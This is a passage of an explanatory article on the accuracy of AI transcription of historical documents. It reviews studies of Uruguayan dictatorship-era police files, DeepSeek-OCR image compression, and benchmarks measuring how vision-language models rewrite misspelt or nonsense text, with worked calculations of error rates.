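| Surya | Document VLM | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| docTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document VLM | 6.20% | 22.45% | 16.14% | 43.65% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 8.18% | 10.87% | 22.42% | 27.33% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |

The median is the error rate of the middle page when all 175 are in order from best to worst, so a few disasters hardly affect it. The mean counts every disaster in full. For docTR, the mean CER is less than twice the median. For Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, it is six and a half times the median, which means that the model transcribed most pages very well and a few extremely badly. If nine pages in ten had a CER of 2%, for example, the remaining tenth would have to average about 94%:

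0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 94% ≈ 11.2%

Five pages with runaway loops, at about 320% each, would produce the same mean. The paper gives no page-by-page figures, so either is possible. Some of the bad scores may not involve wrong words, because the CER also penalises correct text transcribed in a different order.

According to the paper's abstract, VLMs "consistently outperform" traditional systems, but this holds much better for medians than for means. Of the 14 VLM results, 12 beat docTR on median character error rate (CER), but only five beat it on mean CER. Reasoning improved Qwen's median CER but worsened its mean, another sign that reasoning does not help in every case.

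The VLMs compare better with docTR on word errors, where 12 of the 14 results beat docTR's mean, probably because docTR makes many scattered mistakes. A single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error, so docTR's mean WER is three times its mean CER. When a model skips or invents a whole passage, both rates rise by similar amounts. Qwen's mean WER in reasoning mode is only about 1.35 times its mean CER, which suggests that a few lost or added passages account for much of its error.

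### Missing text and corrected spelling

Gardella and colleagues found four recurring kinds of failure in the transcriptions. The first is incomplete transcription, where models skipped text at the beginning, middle or end of a page. Sometimes they began correctly and then repeated the same tokens endlessly, often where the page had a long row of dots. The dots look much alike, which makes the end of the row hard to find from the image.

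The error rates reflect missing text only when there is a correct transcription to compare with, and a historian reading an ordinary archive page usually doesn't have one. An omission also leaves nothing suspicious in the output. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) reports that omission is the characteristic error in an AI-assisted transcription of nineteenth-century prison registers from Havana. The model left out marginal notes, second offences and the short lines that record a prisoner's death. Sanjurjo considers this worse than invention, because an invented detail "announces itself to anyone who checks". That is true for someone who checks against the image, but a reader who has only the transcription may not notice either kind of error.

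Another failure is correcting the document's spelling. One typist had written *avejas*, presumably for *abejas* ("bees"), since *b* and *v* sound the same in Spanish. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected it, despite being prompted to preserve the spelling, but left *permamentes*, a misspelling of *permanentes* ("permanent"), unchanged. An editor could allow for a model that corrected every misspelling, but can't tell from Qwen's output which words it changed. DocTR did not seem to correct spelling, though it sometimes changed words by misreading them.

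Surya, a document VLM from Datalab, corrected less than the other VLMs. But it often wrote English words in the middle of Spanish documents where the print was ambiguous. Gardella and colleagues suggest that Surya has a stronger prior for English, which would also explain why it corrects so little Spanish.

### Words for patches that nobody can read

The researchers found no recoverable text in one badly damaged area of a page. Most of the VLMs they compared wrote plausible words for that area anyway, and the words differed from model to model.

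Because the models disagreed, the words probably came from each model's language prior. If the area had contained faint traces that a machine could use and a person could not, the models should have tended towards the same words. Agreement would have been harder to interpret, because models trained on similar text can favour the same words. The prompt allowed the models to write *ilegible*, but this evidently did not make that mark more probable than an ordinary word. Some researchers train models to mark gaps instead of relying on instructions.

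Blank and nearly blank pages cause the same trouble in cleaner books. FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* ranks models on 2,165 pages from six old natural-history volumes in English, German, French and Latin, which experts transcribed long before today's models existed. FineBooks is a joint project of the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face and the AI research group EleutherAI. The leaderboard scores pages with little text separately because models differ most on them. A model can be very accurate on full pages and still produce what FineBooks calls "runaway hallucination" on nearly empty ones. The ranking has wide margins of error because all the pages come from six books.

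How much damage such a page does to the overall score depends on how one calculates the average. Suppose a model transcribes nine pages of 2,000 characters perfectly. The tenth page has only a 20-character heading, and the model adds 1,000 characters of invented text below it. The CER for that page is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 5,000%. Averaging the ten pages gives 500%, whereas pooling all the characters gives a much lower figure:

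1,000 ÷ (9 × 2,000 + 20) ≈ 5.5%

The leaderboard pools the characters. A librarian could not tell from either figure that nine pages are perfect and one is mostly false. A blank page has no CER, because the true text has no characters to divide by.

Source Library had a related problem with its pairs of photographs. The mean similarity between transcriptions was 91.9%, well below the median, and the fifth percentile was only 28.7%. The low scores include pages where the model answered "blank" for one photograph and described the physical page for the other. Even an accurate description of stained paper is not a transcription, and a search engine would index it as part of the book.

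Gardella and colleagues found that VLMs had also added names to lists that were clearly printed. Lists may encourage this because they have so little grammar. After 20 surnames, another surname is always a likely continuation, and only the image shows that the list has ended. In a police file, a list might record members of a union or people under arrest, and an extra name would put someone in that group without any evidence.

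### One country for another

Models replaced people's names with other people's names, and countries with other countries. These errors are the hardest to notice because the replacement is of the same kind and the sentence remains grammatical.

Suppose a report says that a man travelled to *Argelia* (Algeria), and the model writes *Argentina*. The sentence is still believable, but it describes a different journey. The error takes only three character edits to correct and, like the change from Pereira to Ferreira, barely affects the CER or WER. Argentina borders Uruguay and surely appears far more often than Algeria in writing about it, so a language model would expect it more. Gardella and colleagues explain the real cases similarly, saying that the models have learned which names and countries are likely and sometimes write one of those instead of the one on the page.

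In most of these cases, the researchers could read the original words clearly. They conclude that the failures came from how the model generated text, not from damage to the page. HKUST Library similarly judged from its newspaper clippings that poor vision alone rarely caused high error rates.

The evidence shows that poor print cannot be the whole cause, but the decoder may still not have received a clear view of the word, because a VLM can lose detail when it turns the page into visual tokens. The substitutes also tended to look like the words they replaced, so the image probably had some influence on the choice. The study did not test whether the model lacked visual detail, but one could do so by cropping the whole sentence, enlarging it and running the model again. Cropping only the word would remove context and so weaken the prior as well. If the correct country appeared, the model had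 probably lacked visual detail. If it still wrote the wrong country from a large, clear image, the prior would be a better explanation.

### What the study cannot settle

Gardella and colleagues give selected examples of the failures and use words such as "most" and "frequently", but they do not count how often each failure occurred. The study shows that current VLMs invent names in these files, but an archive couldn't use it to estimate how many false names to expect in a million pages, or to choose the model that invents fewest. It also has no matching count for traditional systems such as DocTR, which can turn one surname into another by misreading a letter. For a person searching the archive, that error has the same effect as an invented name.

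The prompt may have contributed to the inventions. It mentioned Uruguay, the dictatorship and the typewriter, which make some words more likely before a model has read any of the page. With that context, a model may be quicker to fill a smudge with military vocabulary. The researchers did not run the same pages without the sentence giving that context, or without the instruction not to invent text, so the effect of each is unknown. At least one error is hard to blame on the prompt, though, because mentioning Uruguay should not make Surya write English.

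The researchers excluded pages with sensitive personal information to protect people's privacy. A false name would presumably do the most harm on those pages, but the study can't show whether the models handle them any better or worse.

### Scoring names and dates separately

As a remedy, Gardella and colleagues propose marking the important facts in each reference transcription, such as names, dates, identification numbers and places, and scoring them separately. They call this a promising direction but do not build it.

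Suppose a page of 2,000 characters lists 20 people. The model transcribes it perfectly, except that it replaces two of the names, a difference of three edits each, and adds two 15-character names that are not on the page.

CER = (2 × 3 + 2 × 15) ÷ 2,000 = 1.8%

That is about the same as the best median in the study, yet four of the names in the output are false. Scoring the names by recall and precision would show the problem. The model found 18 of the 20 people on the page, a recall of 90%. Of the 22 names it wrote, 18 were right, a precision of 82%. Both measures are necessary because recall alone would not count the two extra people.

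*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026), which compares a VLM with TrOCR, a recogniser built specifically for text, on eighteenth-century print, also finds that the standard measures, CER and WER, give limited insight. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (October 2026), which cites the Uruguayan study, addresses how to evaluate OCR by entity.

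The main drawback is that someone has to mark the names and dates by hand. Leaving that to a language model would introduce new errors. In Active History's *Stop Choosing Tools. Start Building Them* (2026), the historian Jacob Polay describes testing 15 systems that find people, places, organisations and commodities in text. He ran them on OCR text from 100 pages of early modern writing. Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% on a standard measure of accuracy and produced more than 450 false entities. Such errors can't be expected to cancel out in a large collection, because the systems tended to make the same mistake with the same item every time.

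Polay then trained his own small model, which scored 82%. He designed it to favour precision over recall because he considered a hallucinated entry worse than a missed mention. That may be right for a database of merchants, but in a search for someone who disappeared, a missed mention could be the more serious error. An archive would therefore want to see both precision and recall before deciding which to favour.

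### What archives can do with such transcriptions

Most people will find these transcriptions by searching. If a model has written "Ferreira" where the original has "Pereira", a search for Ferreira wrongly returns the page, but the reader can open the scan and see the mistake. The error is very hard to discover for someone searching for Pereira, because the page is missing from the results and they have no reason to open the scan.

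The files themselves contain falsehoods, including claims by paid informants and statements that officials obtained under torture. Historians deal with these by asking who made a statement and why. That method fails for a name that a model invented, because no official or informant wrote it. Someone who doesn't know that the model invented the name might spend a long time looking for a motive behind it.

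Archivists and historians who reported on their use of AI transcription in 2026 generally found it useful but still checked its output. In the University of Southampton's *AI reads centuries-old handwriting to reveal Britain's vast historic shipping trade* (2026), the historian Craig Lambert describes a project on about 100,000 pages of port records. The team trained its software on the handwriting of many port officials and on changes in spelling over the decades. Lambert says the work would have taken years without the software but still needed manual checking.

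Chloë Farr, who studies these tools for libraries and archives, points out in *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (Active History, 2026) that AI companies developed many of them to extract training data from PDF files. A few swapped names probably do little harm in training data. Farr wants archives to use open models that they can run and adapt themselves, and reports that no single model has been the best choice since March 2026. One of these models, Hunyuan-OCR, gives the position of each word on the page, so software can highlight a search result in the scan. Readers can then check a name much faster, though the transcription may still be wrong. On the Uruguayan pages, Hunyuan-OCR had a median character error rate of 4.07% and a mean of 12.46%.

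The Havana project has the most detailed safeguards. According to Sanjurjo, each page gets two readings, and neither reader sees the other's result. The database records confidence for every field and separates what was read on the page from what was inferred from context. Corrections go into a log instead of overwriting the earlier version. People make any decision that changes the meaning of a record. Two readings by the same model would share many errors, so double reading works best with different systems or with a person as one reader.

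A traditional recogniser such as docTR could provide the second reading. Gardella and colleagues saw signs that traditional systems and VLMs fail in different places. They suggest combining the two, but say this needs more experiments. On its median page, docTR got about a quarter of the words wrong, so comparing every word would flag far too many. Comparing only names, dates and numbers might be manageable. If docTR reads "Perelra" and the VLM reads "Ferreira", someone should check the scan.

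People are also working on the text that machines can't read. Mothers and Relatives of the Detained-Disappeared, an organisation of victims' families, has launched LUISA, a Spanish acronym for "Reading Together to Interpret Files". The program lets volunteers anywhere in the world help recover illegible passages from the Berrutti files, according to rwr.fm.

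## DeepSeek-OCR: what happens when the image is compressed

The Uruguayan study left open whether models changed clear names because too little visual detail reached the decoder or because the language prior outweighed that detail. One way to investigate is to vary the visual detail while keeping the decoder the same. DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in October 2025, allows this because it can represent the same page with as few as 64 visual tokens or with several hundred. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) used it in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* to test how much a model's accuracy depends on the text being predictable.

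### How a page becomes 64 tokens

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) wanted to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. If one visual token could carry ten text tokens, a chatbot could store the older parts of a long conversation as pictures of the text, using fewer tokens. OCR is a good test of this idea because researchers can compare the output with the text in the picture.

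The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network examines them, mostly within local windows. A compressor then merges each four by four block of patches into one token, and a larger network relates those tokens to one another across the whole page. Each token therefore covers 64 by 64 pixels, and the number of tokens depends on the size of the image. In Tiny mode, the software shrinks the page to 512 by 512 pixels:

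(512 ÷ 64) × (512 ÷ 64) = 8 × 8 = 64 tokens

| Mode | Image size in pixels | Visual tokens | Text tokens per visual token on a 1,000-token page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 × 512 | 64 | 15.6 |
| Small | 640 × 640 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Base | 1,024 × 1,024 | 256 | 3.9 |
| Large | 1,280 × 1,280 | 400 | 2.5 |

On a US Letter page, a lowercase letter in ten-point type would be about six pixels high in Base mode and three in Tiny. At three pixels, "c" and "e" look nearly the same, so the decoder has to choose largely by which makes the likelier word. Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, point out that the smaller modes lose information in two ways, because the image holds less detail and the model has fewer tokens to record it in. Comparing the modes can't show which loss does more harm.

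In the developers' own tests, precision in Tiny mode fell from 96.5% on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens to 59.1% on pages of 1,200 to 1,300. In Small mode, it fell only from 98.5% to 87.1% across the same range. Wei and his co-authors attribute the decline to complicated layouts and blurred letters. They suggest that the blur could be useful for imitating human forgetting, with older parts of a conversation stored in progressively smaller images. However, the decoder can still write complete sentences after the details are lost.

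### Absurd words in clear print

Liang and colleagues used the Fox benchmark, which has 112 English pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens each. They re-typeset each page so that the original layout would not affect the results. They then made a second version in which they replaced important nouns, verbs and phrases with absurd words, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". The print was just as clear, so a model that relied only on the image should have read both versions about equally well.

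They also altered the spelling of some words and, in the most extreme version, replaced the whole text with random strings of letters. The table gives the average precision in per cent, meaning the share of the output that was correct:

| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.00 | 95.23 | 97.93 |
| Absurd replacements | 76.75 | 91.56 | 97.31 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11 | 88.07 | 93.75 |
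| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.70 | 86.55 | 93.99 |
| Random strings | 19.84 | 42.12 | 61.70 |

The absurd replacements lowered the score by 11.25 points in Tiny mode, 3.67 in Small and only 0.62 in Base. Base's 256 visual tokens evidently gave the model enough detail to copy most of the nonsense. Page length mattered too. In Tiny mode, the score fell by 2.4 points on pages of 600 to 700 tokens and by 23 on pages of 1,100 to 1,200. Results for the longest pages are erratic because the benchmark has few of them.

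According to one original page, something has already appeared "in other issues of the Speaker" and "won't all be repeated here". In the altered version, it has been "breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker" and "won't all be rebound here". DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast".

The image probably did influence the first of these errors. "Square" keeps the first three letters of "Squeaker", although "Speaker" would have been a closer match overall (two edits rather than three). The model seems to have read the beginning of the word and then chosen a much more common one. An unfamiliar spelling can't have caused the second error, because "rebound" is an ordinary English word, although Liang and colleagues call it non-existent. It is merely unlikely in that sentence.

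The model also made a mistake in the unaltered sentence, writing "Special Issue" in place of the words about issues of the *Speaker*. A reader would hardly notice this error, even though it removes the name of the periodical.

### Swapped, shuffled and random letters

In the experiments with swapped letters, the model clearly rewrote some words. Given "ayreadl", it wrote "already". When the researchers shuffled "repeated" into "eepetadr", it wrote the wrong word, "expected".

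In Tiny mode, swaps in 5% of words lowered precision by 4.3 points, and swaps in 10% lowered it by 9.9. If precision counts whole words, these drops are about what one would expect if the model got nearly every altered word wrong and read the others as well as before. In Base mode, swaps in 10% of words lowered precision by 4.2 points, so the model probably copied more than half of the altered words correctly. The results for 5% shuffles are less reliable because the paper prints the same breakdown by page length for 5% and 10%, apparently by mistake.

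For the random text, Liang and colleagues generated strings of two to ten mixed-case letters. They write in their abstract that precision "plummets from approximately 90% to 20%" without linguistic support, but those figures are only for Tiny mode. In Base mode, precision fell from about 98% to 62%.

Even the worst outputs contain some of what was on the page. For "pWxZCks", the model wrote "piwZckus". Ignoring case, it kept six of the seven letters in the right order and added an "i" and a "u", which make the string easier to pronounce. This output would get no credit under whole-word scoring.

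### Why other systems did better

Liang and colleagues also tested other systems on the ordinary and random texts. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline that finds the lines of text and then recognises each one, fell only from 94.4% on the ordinary text to 89.5% on the random text, which shows that the random letters were legible at normal size. Among the end-to-end models, which transcribe a whole page in one step, HunyuanOCR lost 59.8 points, Nougat 58.9 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 51.2.

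The paper concludes that all end-to-end systems depend severely on language priors, but two models in that group did much better than the others. On random strings, the smaller version of MonkeyOCR scored 71.55% and the larger one 79.97%. Liang and colleagues class MonkeyOCR as end-to-end, whereas Wei and colleagues list it among the pipelines. It has features of both, because it divides the page into regions and then uses a VLM to read each one separately.

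MonkeyOCR's scores suggest that a system with a language model in its decoder can still read random text. Reading smaller regions can give a model more visual detail for each letter, an advantage MonkeyOCR shares with PaddleOCR. PaddleOCR and DeepSeek-OCR therefore differ both in how much language they have learned and in how much visual detail they get for each letter, and comparing their scores doesn't separate the two effects.

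A pipeline can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. MinerU scored below 10% on the random text because it treated the whole page as one box. Nonsense text had little effect on PaddleOCR, but on the real Uruguayan documents, where it appears as PP-OCRv5, its median character error rate was about four times that of Qwen 3.6.

### What the fall to 20% measures

The 68 points lost in Tiny mode may not all have been guesswork, although Liang and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy to "linguistic hallucination". Random strings differ from English in more than predictability. DeepSeek-OCR's vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so a common word is often a single token, while a random string breaks into several fragments that the decoder has rarely produced in that order. The writing in the encoder's training images was mostly real text, so the encoder may also represent familiar words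 better. Mixed case adds another difficulty, since "C" and "c" differ mainly in size.

Even a model that used the image carefully would do much worse on random strings. Suppose the print is so blurred that it narrows each letter to two candidates. For the word "the", these might be "t" or "f", "h" or "b", and "e" or "c". Of the eight combinations, only "the" is a word, so the model gets it right. A random string with equally blurred letters has eight combinations and nothing to favour any of them:

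(1/2) × (1/2) × (1/2) = 1/8 = 12.5%

Precision falls from 100% to 12.5%, although the image contained the same evidence both times. The model had produced its ordinary transcriptions by combining incomplete evidence with knowledge of English, so the drop does not mean that it had guessed 87.5% of them.

Results by page length suggest that much of the loss in Base mode comes from the random strings themselves. Precision on random text was 63.5% for pages of 600 to 700 tokens and 62.4% for pages of 1,300 to 1,400. Doubling the amount of text per visual token made almost no difference, so crowding can hardly explain why more than a third of the output was wrong. In Tiny mode, by contrast, precision fell from 26.8% to 8.4% over the same range.

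Comparing scores on the same kind of text at different compression levels measures the effect of compression more fairly, because the text's unfamiliarity stays the same. Going from Base to Tiny lowered scores by 9.9 points on ordinary English, 20.6 on absurd text and 41.9 on random strings. Compression did more damage when the language prior could help less.

Percentage points can exaggerate this pattern, however, since the same handicap costs few points when a model is nearly perfect and many when it is near 50%. Odds avoid the problem. In Base mode, the odds of correct output were about 47 to 1 for ordinary text (97.93 ÷ 2.07) and 1.6 to 1 for random strings (61.70 ÷ 38.30). Dividing the first by the second shows how much the change of text reduced the odds:

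| Change from ordinary English | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd replacements | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Random strings | 30 | 27 | 29 |

For random strings, the reduction is nearly the same in every mode. Bayes' rule would predict this if predictable text multiplied the odds by a fixed amount, but a fixed handicap from unfamiliar strings would produce the same pattern, so the random-string test can't distinguish the two explanations. With absurd replacements, the reduction grows as the number of visual tokens falls. Most of the surrounding text is still normal English, so the objection about unfamiliar strings is much weaker here. This growth with compression is the best evidence in the paper that the model relies more on context when it has less visual information.

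Another approach is to change the language model and keep the test the same. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a way to restore language ability that a VLM lost when it learned to handle images. The restored model gained one point out of 50 or so on stylised lettering, where context can help, and lost seven on nonsense strings such as "PEAEC". A stronger prior may have caused that loss, but the model also became much worse at answering questions about documents, so its reading may have deteriorated overall.

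Liang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-OCR multiple-choice questions about the pages, and it scored about 20%, near chance. This score is weak evidence of how well the model transcribes, because the decoder got only 27.7% right even when the researchers gave it the correct text, and Wei and colleagues had said that they did not train the model as a chatbot.

### What happens on longer pages

Liang and colleagues then put more and more text into a single image, using stories written by GPT-5.1. One began with a character, Lin Mian, seeing a phonograph in a bookstore on Xingfu Road. When the image held 2,500 tokens of text, Base mode reproduced the opening almost perfectly, but changed the street to "Yingxiu Road" and described the bookstore as "second-hand".

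At 3,000 tokens, the transcription began by comparing the growth of the Internet to a "sawmilling machine", then mentioned a second-hand bookstore on "Kingfisher Road". The model apparently recognised the bookstore and part of the street name and invented the rest. At 3,500 tokens, the model kept repeating "The first time in the past". The story begins with "The first time", so a correctly read phrase may have started the loop.

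These failures began at a point consistent with the developers' estimate of how far they could compress text. Wei and colleagues had found that precision declined beyond about ten text tokens per visual token. Base mode has 256 visual tokens, so the ratio is 9.8 at 2,500 text tokens and 11.7 at 3,000.

Precision reached zero at about 8,500 tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes and at 10,500 in Small. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much information the image can carry. But if that were the cause, Large mode should have lasted longer than Tiny, because it has more than six times as many visual tokens. Training length is a simpler explanation for the collapse at 8,500. Wei and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so a page that needs a longer transcription exceeds anything it was trained on. This doesn't explain why Small mode lasted longer.

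Zhuang, Liang and colleagues studied the transition in more detail in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026). They divided books into blocks, joined the blocks in random order and rendered the text as images. They say this forced DeepSeek-OCR to rely solely on the image. That claim is too strong, because grammar and story still helped within each block, which was about a quarter of a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* or a passage of similar length.

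As the text got longer, the model was first nearly perfect, then unpredictable, and finally unable to read the page at all. In the unpredictable range, Zhuang and colleagues moved the text by up to 16 pixels and kept the best result, which brought the error below 5% on nearly every failed page. The image had contained the necessary detail, but the letters had fallen awkwardly across the borders between patches. Someone without the correct text couldn't tell which position was best. Moving the text did not help with the longest texts.

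To test whether the letters had become too small, the researchers placed short and long texts on canvases of the same size, with equally small letters. The model still read the short texts better, and the researchers conclude that the long texts exceeded the capacity of the visual tokens. That is possible, but the short texts covered only part of the canvas, so each token that covered text held about as many letters in both cases. A decoder that loses track of its position in a long transcription could produce the same result.

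Their formula for the chance of collapse is:

Z = w₀ + 2.91 log V + 5.53 log G

probability of collapse = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Z))

G is the number of characters per visual token, V is the number of text lines within the height of one patch, and w₀ is a constant for each image size. If V stays the same, doubling G multiplies the odds of collapse by 2^5.53, or about 46. This is why the transcription of one page can be almost perfect while that of a somewhat longer page is useless. The formula also fitted two other VLMs after the researchers adjusted the constant.

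### Later compressed readers

DeepSeek's developers did not address Liang and colleagues' criticism in their later paper, *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026), which came out the same month, and did not test the new version on absurd or random text. The new version uses between 256 and 1,120 visual tokens, so it has no equivalent of the Tiny and Small modes. *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), which reuses the original encoder, also keeps only Base and a mode that adds enlarged sections of the page. Neither paper gives guesswork as a reason for dropping the smallest modes, but the worst of Liang's results no longer apply to these systems.

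In actual use, the new version of DeepSeek-OCR repeated text in 4.17% of its transcriptions of users' images, down from 6.25%, and in 2.88% of its transcriptions of PDF files, down from 3.69%. The developers measured repetition because they had no correct text to compare with, but this measure can't detect invented passages that don't repeat. Text errors on newspapers rose slightly, which the developers attribute partly to the limit on visual tokens. The new version also still rewrites some misspelt words.

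*Carry the Fine Print* (Huang, Zhang and Chen, November 2026) shows more directly that losing visual evidence can cause a model to keep generating text until it reaches the output limit. The paper tests OvisOCR2, another document VLM, with about half the visual tokens discarded before they reach the decoder. With all its tokens, the model reached the limit on 10 of 1,651 pages. With about half, it did so on 15 pages under the paper's own method, 29 when the image was shrunk instead, and 65 to 347 under five rival methods.

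The language model was the same in every case, and the compressed versions all used nearly the same number of tokens, so neither a stronger prior nor the token count can explain the difference. The difference came from which details survived compression. The researchers' method keeps selected tokens and adds information to them from the neighbouring tokens it discards. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because the other five ran with lower numerical precision in part of the decoder.

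*Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (2026) tested computer code, which Liang and colleagues did not, and found that packing it densely into images made models misread characters. These errors did the most harm when the researchers required an exact match, because a single wrong character can turn one variable name into another.

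## Misspelt but legible text: models that correct what they copy

Shrinking the page left DeepSeek-OCR with too little detail to read unusual words reliably. Other models change unusual words even when the print is large and clear, mostly to the common words they resemble. Several research teams have measured how often this happens by deliberately misspelling words. They found that it happens anywhere from almost never to more than half the time, depending on the model, how closely the misspelling resembles the normal word, and what surrounds it.

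### Signs with an extra letter

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs so that "PULL" read "PULLa" and "MOTEL" read "MMOTEL". Models such as Qwen2-VL still answered with the original words. The researchers call this semantic hallucination, because the answer makes sense as language but does not match the image.

To measure it, they collected more than 1,730 test items from public collections of street signs, number plates, road scenes and industrial labels. They favoured text that a language prior can't help with, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare words. In one task, the model lists every word it can see, and a word counts only if all its letters are right. In the other, the model chooses among up to four answers. A wrong answer may look like the right one, be a related word or appear elsewhere in the same photograph.

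On the two tasks combined, people scored 96.8 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2. These are old models, and the gap reflects ordinary misreadings as well as corrections. The researchers also favoured partly hidden words, low contrast and odd typefaces, and a misreading lowers a model's score as much as a correction does.

They looked for the cause in the layers through which a language model passes its input. At each layer, they estimated how strongly the model favoured the false token it eventually wrote over the true one:

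tendency to hallucinate = p(false token) ÷ [p(false token) + p(true token)]

Liu and colleagues also measured how much of the attention among the visual tokens went to the area containing the text. Layers with more attention on the text tended to favour the false token less, with a rank correlation between −0.68 and −0.80 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). They suggest that this attention prevents the hallucination. But layers at different depths do different work, so both measures could change with depth without one causing the other.

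Their remedy needs no training. The software uses the model's own attention to locate the text, picks the layer that attends to it most, and mixes a little of that layer's state into the last layer before the model chooses a token:

corrected state = 0.9 × last layer + 0.1 × chosen layer

This raised the score of a small Qwen2.5-VL model by 5.5 points, to 53.8. Mini-Monkey gained 4.1 points, and LLaVA-NeXT, which is weaker at reading text, gained only 0.6. Although it made answers about ordinary text worse, using a randomly chosen middle layer also reduced hallucination, so attention to the text may not be the whole explanation. Mini-Monkey gained less from two other remedies, 1.0 point from training on about 10,000 edited images and 0.3 from being asked to check its first answer against the image.

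### Scrambled words on a full page

A team at Amazon ran a larger test on documents, which *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* describes. They took 1,455 pages of web text (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean), changed about 5% of the characters and typeset the result in clear nine-point print. The benchmark is called FaithC4. Since the researchers had printed the misspellings themselves, they knew exactly what a faithful transcription should contain. They altered words in three ways, and also kept a normal version of every page:

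| Alteration | "standard" becomes | Share of English words altered |
|---|---|---|
| Inner letters scrambled | sdanartd | 7.3% |
| Similar-looking letters | stsndord | 7.7% |
| Random letters | xkpmewqi | 4.1% |

The general-purpose models got a prompt that asked for the text of the page and did not mention misspellings. The next table shows how many percentage points each alteration added to the word error rate (WER) in English, for eight of the 15 systems:

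| System | Type | Scrambled | Similar-looking | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General VLM | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document VLM | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 3.31 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| olmOCR 2 | Document VLM | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
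| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

The two traditional OCR systems did well, but the results of document VLMs and general-purpose VLMs overlap a good deal. The researchers conclude that traditional OCR does best, followed by document VLMs and then general-purpose VLMs. They attribute this order to the strength of each group's language prior, which they did not measure.

Gemini 3 Flash does not fit that explanation easily. It surely knows English at least as well as a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, yet it lost almost no accuracy, and none of its mistakes on scrambled words restored the original word. Among Qwen models of different sizes, the largest were never the worst affected. Misspellings did the most harm to the smallest Qwen3.5 model and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. A model can evidently have a strong prior and still copy what is on the page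 if it can read the print well. Gemini 3 Flash could not read cuneiform as well, and there it replaced sheep with apples. Its English result covers only 456 of the 500 pages.

The ranking does not hold in other languages. In Chinese, Qwen3-VL-4B was the least affected system, and its error rate even fell slightly. Tesseract got 40% of unaltered Korean words wrong, so its robustness to misspellings would be little use to a Korean archive.

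### What the rewriting percentages count

To separate rewriting from ordinary misreading, the researchers sorted each system's mistakes on scrambled English words by whether the output was the original unscrambled word, close to the printed string, vaguely like it, or unrelated. The original word made up 58.6% of olmOCR's mistakes, 27.4% of Qwen3.5-4B's, and none of Tesseract's or docTR's.

The researchers describe these figures as shares of all the altered words, which would mean that olmOCR corrected more than half of them. In fact they are shares of the mistakes. There is no category for words that a system copied correctly, and the four kinds add up to 100%. Elsewhere, the researchers report that olmOCR got 4.81% of the scrambled words wrong, so the share it rewrote is:

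0.586 × 4.81% ≈ 2.8%

The same calculation gives 0.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 4.8% for InternVL3.5-4B. So although rewriting is a common kind of mistake in this test, the models rarely do it. Even InternVL, the worst system, copied about nine in ten scrambled words correctly.

### Mistakes on words nobody altered

Scrambled words also seem to make a model misread the normal words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on normal pages. On pages with scrambled words, it got 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong, 7.3 times the normal rate. An average English page has about 600 words, of which about 44 are scrambled. That works out to 16 mistakes on the other 555 words, up from two when nothing is scrambled. The model makes fewer than two mistakes on the scrambled words themselves.

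For olmOCR, a document VLM, the error rate on unaltered words rose about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. The researchers report that it rose at most 7.3-fold for general-purpose VLMs and at most 2.7-fold for traditional systems.

One reason may be that the nonsense the model has just copied gives it little help in predicting the next word. The model may also lose its place and skip a line, in which case every word on that line counts as a mistake, even though the researchers altered few of them. Knowing where on the page the extra mistakes occurred would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers do not report this.

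Another of their experiments casts some doubt on the size of the effect. When asked to copy only a highlighted scrambled word from a page, Qwen3-VL-4B failed to copy it exactly 31% of the time, compared with about 4% in full transcriptions. If it failed as often in full transcriptions, the scrambled words alone would add about 2.2 points to the WER (0.31 × 7.3), two thirds of the actual 3.31-point increase. Finding a highlighted word is a harder task, since the model also missed 3.6% of the normal ones, but the difference is so large that the method of matching output to page may have assigned some mistakes to the wrong words.

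### Inside one model

The highlighting experiment was meant to show where rewriting begins. The researchers highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B what the word was. They did this with the word spelt normally and with each kind of misspelling, and recorded the model's state just before it began its answer.

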